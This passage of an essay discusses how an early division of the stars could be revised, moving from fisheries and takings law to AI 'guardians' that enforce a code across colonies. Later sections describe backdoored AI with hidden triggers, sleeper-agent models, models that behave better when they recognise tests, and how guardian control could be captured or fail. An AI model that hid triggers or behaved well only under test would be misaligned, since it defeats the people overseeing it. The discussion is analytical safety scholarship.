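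The quota system had also overlooked Māori, who had an older claim. The Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 had promised that they would keep their fisheries, and in 1987 a court stopped the government from bringing more species into the system while Māori claims were unresolved. A 1989 law gave Māori 10% of existing quota. In 1992 the government gave them NZ$150 million towards buying half of Sealord, a company that held more than a quarter of all quota, and promised them 20% of the quota for any species added later. In return, Māori gave up all further commercial fishing claims.

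The 1992 settlement took nothing from existing quota holders by force. It was possible because quota was measurable, a large quota holder was for sale, and some species were not yet in the quota system. Agreeing on how to divide the assets among the tribes took until 2004.

### Whether holders should be compensated

Even if paying holders makes it easier to take rights back, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in his 1986 article *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that governments should not routinely pay them. He treats the risk of a new law like any other business risk. Governments don't compensate a company whose product goes out of fashion, so investors try to foresee that loss. They should have the same reason to foresee a change in the law.

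Suppose a factory costs 80 to build and will produce goods worth 100, but there is an even chance that people will find out it is harmful and ban it before it produces anything. On average it is worth 50, so it shouldn't be built, and without compensation nobody will build it. If the government promises to pay 100 after a ban, the builder gets 100 either way and makes a profit of 20, so the promise leads to a bad investment.

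In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) gives a different reason for leaving some holders alone: someone who complied with the old rule has already prevented much of the harm, so applying a new rule to them achieves less, and they have to pay to adjust. This argument doesn't depend on what is fair to the holder.

Suppose, for example, that a plant with no filter does $10 million of harm. An old type of filter costs $1.5 million and leaves $1 million of harm, while a new type costs $2 million and leaves $0.3 million. A new plant should install the new type, since the filter and the remaining harm total $2.3 million, compared with $2.5 million for the old type. A plant that already has the old type should keep it, because replacing it would cost $2 million and prevent only $0.7 million of harm. But an existing plant with no filter should install the new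 type, because the same $2 million would prevent $9.7 million of harm. Many old American coal plants had no equipment for removing sulphur dioxide, so they had little claim to an exemption under Shavell's argument.

Large moral errors are like the plant without a filter, because the gain from correcting them is far larger than the disruption of adjusting. An example would be learning that the minds running on a holder's computers are suffering. If people learn only that the computers' design wastes 3% of a star's output, the holder may as well keep them.

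Defenders of compensation reply that people can't plan for or insure against every legal change. Many New York taxi drivers had put all their savings into one medallion, and the city itself had auctioned medallions and advertised them as a good investment. A government that never pays may also take rights too readily, even when holders lose more than anyone else gains. The legal scholar Frank Michelman argued in 1967 that uncompensated takings discourage everyone who fears being next. He proposed that governments compensate holders when that damage exceeds the cost of arranging payment.

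The reply is weaker when everyone knew from the start that the rights might change. Unlike the drivers, holders in a provisional division would have accepted their shares on that understanding. Minds created later on those shares would not have agreed to those terms, and their claims don't depend on whether the holder is compensated.

An authority could mostly resolve the apparent conflict between Kaplow's argument and the earlier finding that compensation stops holders from burning their fuel before a review. It would pay for unspent fuel but not for machines that serve only a mistaken purpose. Fuel is just as useful to the next holder, so the current holder should save it as carefully as if it were sure to keep the star, and payment gives it a reason to. The machines are worthless to the next holder apart from their materials, and a holder that doubts its own values has a reason to build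 fewer of them if it won't be compensated.

### What a division of the stars could copy

The East Asian land reforms depended on a power that was independent of the landlords and could overrule them. A similar power might exist while everyone still lives around the Sun. Once holders have fortified separate stars, it may be unable to overrule them unless it already has forces in place.

The spectrum auction worked because buyers valued the frequencies at about twice what the stations wanted for them, and money let both sides share the gain. An authority dividing up stars could instead trade from the regions it had kept unassigned, which would at first be large enough to offer a thousand empty stars for one settled star. This would be a sensible way to free a star that someone needed for its location, or to rescue minds suffering there. It would not reduce a mistaken value system's share, because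 that value system would receive a thousand stars for each one it gave up.

Television stations also kept an audience when their channels changed. The founders could likewise entitle each holder to a certain amount of starlight in a certain region rather than to particular stars. The authority could then reassign stars before settlement by sending a message. Reassignment after settlement would be far harder than retuning a transmitter, because the holder would have to move its machines and inhabitants across light-years.

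New Zealand's fishing shares worked because one government set the total catch each year and could inspect the boats. An authority could manage a swarm of energy collectors around a single star the same way, by measuring the output and changing each holder's percentage. It could not easily pool the output of stars a thousand light-years apart, because energy sent between them would take at least a thousand years to arrive.

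Diluting existing claims works better for galaxies that nobody has reached. If holders own shares of the unsettled total, an authority can admit a new claimant by issuing more shares, without taking a particular galaxy from anyone. Suppose each review may give newcomers up to a tenth of all shares, including the new ones. The original holders would keep at least 90% after the first review but could have less than half after the seventh.

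## Whether AI systems could enforce a revision clause

A government enforced New Zealand's fishing quotas, but no such government would have power over a holder of resources around a distant star. Human enforcers also die, take bribes and change their minds, so some writers suggest leaving enforcement to AI systems, which need not age or change sides.

In the bargaining model, side A's promise of restraint fails because A can break it once its chance of winning a war, *p*, has risen. If an AI enforcer stronger than both sides always fights whoever breaks the agreement, *p* stays near zero however fast A grows, so A does best to accept whatever the agreement gives it. The enforcer could also correct a mistake when side B would lose more in a war than it would gain from the correction, since A would have no reason to resist an enforcer on B's side.

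In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest that AI could solve the commitment problem. People who disagree about values but can live with a compromise would jointly design AI systems whose goal is to carry it out, and give those systems the military means to do so.

### How an AI could keep to a constitution

MacAskill restates the method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, using the example of a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution:

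1. The founders build an AI that understands the constitution and has its enforcement as a goal.
2. They give it the means, either by letting it run the country or by making every military and police machine obey the constitution and consult the AI when the meaning is unclear.
3. They store copies in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. They keep the original version and restart it to check that the working AIs, which change as they learn, still hold their original goals.

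MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that the institution could restart many copies of the original, describe the case differently to each, and take a majority vote. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the case, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting doesn't help against a mistake that most copies are likely to make. If a misleading case gives each copy a 60% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time.

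These checks could also block the learning that a revision clause depends on. A later mind would disagree with the original whether it had made moral progress or its goal had been corrupted. If the powers of 1700 had stored a judge of this kind, it might have reported the abolition of slavery as a fault in its successors. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution afraid enough of such changes could keep its AIs away from any argument that unsettles them, even if this ended progress in philosophy.

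They think it is plausibly better for an institution to resist every change except those from sources it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill likewise thinks that values that specify how they should change could persist. A constitution for dividing cosmic resources could therefore include a revision procedure. The founders would have to tell the original judge to check only whether its successors had followed that procedure, not whether it agreed with the result.

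Finnveden and colleagues are confident that information can survive for millions of years and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that anyone can give an AI the intended goal and keep that goal fixed. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. MacAskill thinks two rival countries could do something similar by treaty, if each could verify that all military and police AIs in both countries were loyal to the treaty.

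### A guardian on every probe

Forethought's proposal for guardians applies the same idea to space. Forethought calls them nightwatchmen, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. Every guardian would enforce one universal code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. The second rule covers possibilities such as *vacuum decay*, a change in empty space that would spread at light speed and destroy everything it reached, though nobody knows whether anyone could trigger it.

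A guardian travels on each probe and stays stronger than anyone else in the colony the probe founds. To do this, it may have to watch the growth of local industry and make sure that any new AI is either loyal to it or too weak to interfere. It lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself. It also inspects how people use computers and other resources. If people in different star systems make a contract, they can ask their guardians to enforce it, and the guardians might also collect taxes for shared projects. Otherwise, the inhabitants govern themselves.

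Legitimate authorities can send the guardians new policies, for example after a vote to prohibit something. They could also warn the guardians of a newly discovered way to destroy the universe, though Forethought expects people to know the main dangers before they leave the solar system. The guardians have to be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space, because settlers might outrun or overpower any guardian sent later.

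Forethought wants guardians so reliable that the expected number of failures, over all settlements and the whole future, is well below one. Storing the code that reliably would be easy. At the invented error rate used earlier, eleven copies of the code on each probe would leave about two trillion of 4 × 10²⁰ settlements with an error after ten billion years, but seventeen copies would reduce the expected number to about 0.0001. It is much harder to ensure that an AI acts on the stored code as its founders intended.

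A revision clause can tolerate more failures than a ban on vacuum decay. If one guardian in a thousand ignores a revision order, 99.9% of the shares are still reassigned, whereas a single guardian that allows vacuum decay could kill everyone the decay can reach.

The guardians might not be permanent. Forethought suggests that they could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion has cut groups of galaxies off from one another, because a disaster in one group could no longer spread to the others. Most lives may come after that point, and few of them would be under surveillance. Forethought concedes that this would leave suffering unchecked. It would also leave no one to enforce revision orders within each group, even though messages could still travel there.

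### Why the enforcer has to be on site

If someone conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may take millions of years to find out and respond. Forethought adds that each neighbour would probably prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave punishment to someone else. Because violators are unlikely to be punished afterwards, the guardians have to prevent violations.

In a note credited to Kevin Kohler, Forethought says that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the 19th century. In three months, a signal travels a quarter of a light-year, more than 500 times the distance to Neptune. One government could therefore cover all the planets in the solar system, but the nearest star beyond the Sun is 17 times as far away as a signal could travel in that time.

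Three months may be too low a limit. Spain held the Philippines for over 300 years, even though letters from Madrid went by way of Mexico for much of that time and could take more than a year. But even in two years, a message could not reach another star. Spanish officials overseas could also suspend royal orders they thought unwise, using the formula "I obey but do not comply". A government that depends on distant agents has to leave them some discretion, which they can use to ignore a revision.

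With a loyal guardian already at the star, like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes, the authority needs to send only a message.

### From protecting property to moving it

The guardians Forethought describes would make an early division harder to revise, because they would protect each holder's property against everyone, including an authority that had learned the division was wrong. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the LessWrong critic's essay, objects to this kind of permanent claim. A new prohibition could restrict what holders do with their stars, but it would not transfer any of those stars to someone else.

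For the guardians to transfer shares, their code would have to specify that a holder owns a star only until a valid order reassigns it. Otherwise, they would treat the new owner as a thief. They would also need the power to take over collectors, launchers and computers, whereas most of Forethought's rules only require them to stop people from doing things. They would need instructions on how much energy to leave for the inhabitants, and on what to do if no order ever came.

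A guardian could also keep a holder from rushing to act before a review, by measuring the holder's stockpile on site and blocking withdrawals above a limit. It could count new minds and require a bond for each one before anyone runs it.

The new holder might be able to send designs and its own digital members as signals instead of traveling. The guardian could then have local machines build from the designs. The new holder could take over a star a hundred light-years away about a century after the order.

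All this would require more surveillance and a much wider remit, and a guardian with the power to reassign stars could give them to worse holders. Forethought already expects that a guardian might have to monitor every large industrial facility, and accepts that this would make the future worse for people who value privacy or self-determination. It says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only the narrow universal code.

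The founders could reduce this danger by capping how much of a holder's share any order may move per century. With a cap of 10%, for instance, a bad order would do limited damage before anyone could reverse it, at least for stars close enough to receive the reversal in time.

### Who may give the guardians orders

A guardian would need to recognise a genuine order. In a *digital signature* scheme, the authority signs each message with a secret key, and the guardian checks the signature with a matching public key that cannot be used to sign. The schemes most widely used today would fail against a large quantum computer, so the US standards agency NIST published replacements in 2024. Nobody has proved that these will stay secure for decades, let alone for millions of years.

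The founders could divide the power to sign among several keyholders. Suppose there are seven, and before a review each key has a 10% chance of being stolen and a separate 10% chance of being lost. If an order needs four signatures, there is about a 0.27% chance that thieves can forge one, and the same chance that the authority can no longer issue any. If it needs six, the chance of forgery falls to less than one in 100,000, but the chance that no order is possible rises to 15%. Over thousands of years, the risks to different keys would also be linked, because a single war or conspiracy could reach several keyholders at once.

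A valid signature shows who holds the keys without establishing that they are entitled to them. In April 1378, the cardinals of the Catholic Church elected a pope, and in September most of them elected a rival. Both men could claim that the proper body had elected them. Europe's rulers took sides, largely according to their alliances, and the Church had no single accepted pope again until 1417.

Distance would make such a split worse. Suppose two branches of the authority, a thousand light-years apart, issue contradictory orders on the same day. If guardians obey whichever valid order arrives first, each branch controls the stars nearest to it. If guardians instead do nothing when orders conflict, a guardian beside one branch has to wait a thousand years to be sure that no conflicting order is coming. Under that rule, anyone who can create a rival branch could block every revision, which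 would benefit the present holders.

Forethought leaves open who should vote on new rules and how. A vote run from the centre of a galaxy 50,000 light-years in radius would take at least 150,000 years, because the proposal would have to reach the farthest stars, the votes would have to come back and the result would have to go out again.

### How hard the code should be to change

Forethought calls its own proposal a lock-in event and accepts that a bad code could be disastrous. It responds that people should settle the code only after careful reflection, delaying launches if necessary. It also argues that guardians enforcing a short list of rules would leave far more for later people to decide than the alternatives would. For example, a single AI ruler could make every important decision in each star system, or one value system could fill space with identical blissful minds.

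That reply is weaker for a code that also transfers property, because people disagree much more about who should own the stars than about whether to destroy the universe. The founders could set different thresholds for different changes. Germany's constitution allows most amendments by two-thirds majorities but forbids any that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the division of the country into states. A code for guardians might likewise allow transfers by a simple majority, require a larger one to change the procedure, and forbid anyone to cancel future reviews. But if the founders made the wrong rule unamendable, the guardians would enforce it indefinitely.

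Finnveden and colleagues describe a more gradual approach, in which an institution first aims to be stable for a few decades and extends its expected life as it learns. People could try guardians within the solar system on short mandates and rewrite their code after each trial. Once a guardian has left for another galaxy, people can change its code only in ways the code already permits.

### One flaw in every copy

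If all guardians share a design, they may share a bug, and nobody in their colonies is strong enough to stop them. Forethought suggests building guardians with very different designs that enforce the same rules, but notes that more designs raise the chance that at least one is flawed.

Suppose each guardian design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all the guardians fail. If ten designs are each used in a tenth of the colonies, there is almost no chance that all of them fail, but nearly a 10% chance that at least one does. One design is therefore safer if a single failure could destroy everything. Ten designs are better for enforcing a revision clause, because they make it very unlikely that revision becomes impossible everywhere, and the average share of colonies with a faulty guardian is 1% either way. Forethought's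 guardians might have to both prevent such destruction and enforce revision, and these two jobs favour opposite choices.

A compromise would put three designs on every probe and require two to agree. If flaws in the designs were independent, by the same arithmetic at least two of the three would be flawed only about 0.03% of the time. But designs made separately tend to fail on the same cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of a program, which students at two American universities had written independently from one specification. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because the programmers had made similar mistakes on the hard cases.

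### Whoever is strongest at launch

The founders might not negotiate the code as equals. *How to make the future better* warns that once AI can do all human work, a country's military and entire economy could in principle be aligned to a single person. That person could write the guardians' code alone, and it would then be protected for millions of years by the same measures that would protect a fair constitution.

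The earlier example of two value systems suggests how much risk of capture would be acceptable. If guardians let people move nine-tenths of the mistaken half instead of a fifth, the right view's expected share would rise from 0.55 to 0.725. Let *k* be the chance that someone captures the design and takes everything.

| Who captures the design | Guardians still help if *k* is below |
|---|---|
| One of the two sides, equally likely to be the right one | 78% |
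| The same, but value rises with the square root of resources | 29% |
| Someone who serves neither side | 24% |

These limits are based on the assumption that nobody could take everything if there were no guardians. If one party could already do that, building guardians adds less danger.

In *On owning galaxies*, Lermen doubts that a superhuman AI would respect human property. The same doubt applies to a guardian, which people would have deliberately made stronger than everyone around it. Finnveden and colleagues answer part of this concern. They argue that human-level AI would be enough for a stable institution, and that a dominant institution could use slow and expensive safety methods because it would have no competitors. A guardian that has to control superintelligent colonists could not rely on either advantage.

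### What anyone can verify about an AI's goals in 2026

Forethought's condition requires a way to show that an AI has a particular goal and no hidden one. Finnveden and colleagues would test the AI in many simulated situations and also examine its internal workings. They point out that testing could miss an AI that misbehaves only on an input testers cannot produce. For example, someone could multiply two huge prime numbers and build an AI that behaves perfectly until it sees the two primes. Nobody else could work out the primes from the product with known methods, but the builder could send them to the AI at any time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the maker of a classifier can hide a trigger that no practical test of its behaviour will reveal. A party that captured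 the design could therefore build an AI that passes its rivals' tests despite having a hidden trigger.

Experiments have produced milder versions of the problem in language models. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

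Inspectors can sometimes find a hidden goal in an AI system. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging for a treaty that gives both sides full access to the AI enforcing it, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was much weaker than an enforcer would have to be.

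A model's good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret if the model can recognise the test. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported in 2025 that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. They also found that the models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested, which they often did, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and backed by some 30 countries, says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

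Forethought also hopes for *formally verified* software, which is mathematically proved to meet its specification. Engineers had done this by 2009 for seL4, an operating system core of under 10,000 lines of code. Such proofs could cover a guardian's signature checks and perhaps the locks on its weapons. But nobody has precisely specified what it means for a large neural network to have the goal of upholding a constitution, so no proof can yet show that a guardian has that goal.

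Inspectors in 2026 can therefore sometimes detect a bad goal, but they cannot certify that an AI has no bad goals. Later methods may do better, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of the analysis of other AIs. Forethought's condition may be met before anyone launches a probe, but a guardian designed with today's methods would not meet it.

### One bargain in place of many

The scheme mostly moves the problem of unequal power to the time when the guardians are designed. If the guardians work, later changes in wealth or weapons no longer decide what happens at each review, but the founders' relative strength during the design decides what the guardians enforce and whose orders they obey.

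Settling the question of power in the design could still be an improvement. Before launch, everyone is close enough to inspect the design and object to it, and no one has yet fortified a star. If the parties are evenly matched and unsure who will be stronger later, each has a selfish reason to accept fair rules. But the founders would know less about ethics than anyone after them, and a single country or company might be far ahead in AI when they met. Settling the question this early is better only if several parties can still refuse the design and each can verify what the others are putting on the probes.

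Even then, a rising power that could not defeat the guardians could threaten the keyholders or replace them with its supporters, and the guardians would carry out its orders because the signatures were valid. The founders could assign guardians to protect the keyholders too, but those guardians would need a rule for telling a lawful change of keyholders from a coup, and the founders would have to write that rule before they knew what either would look like.
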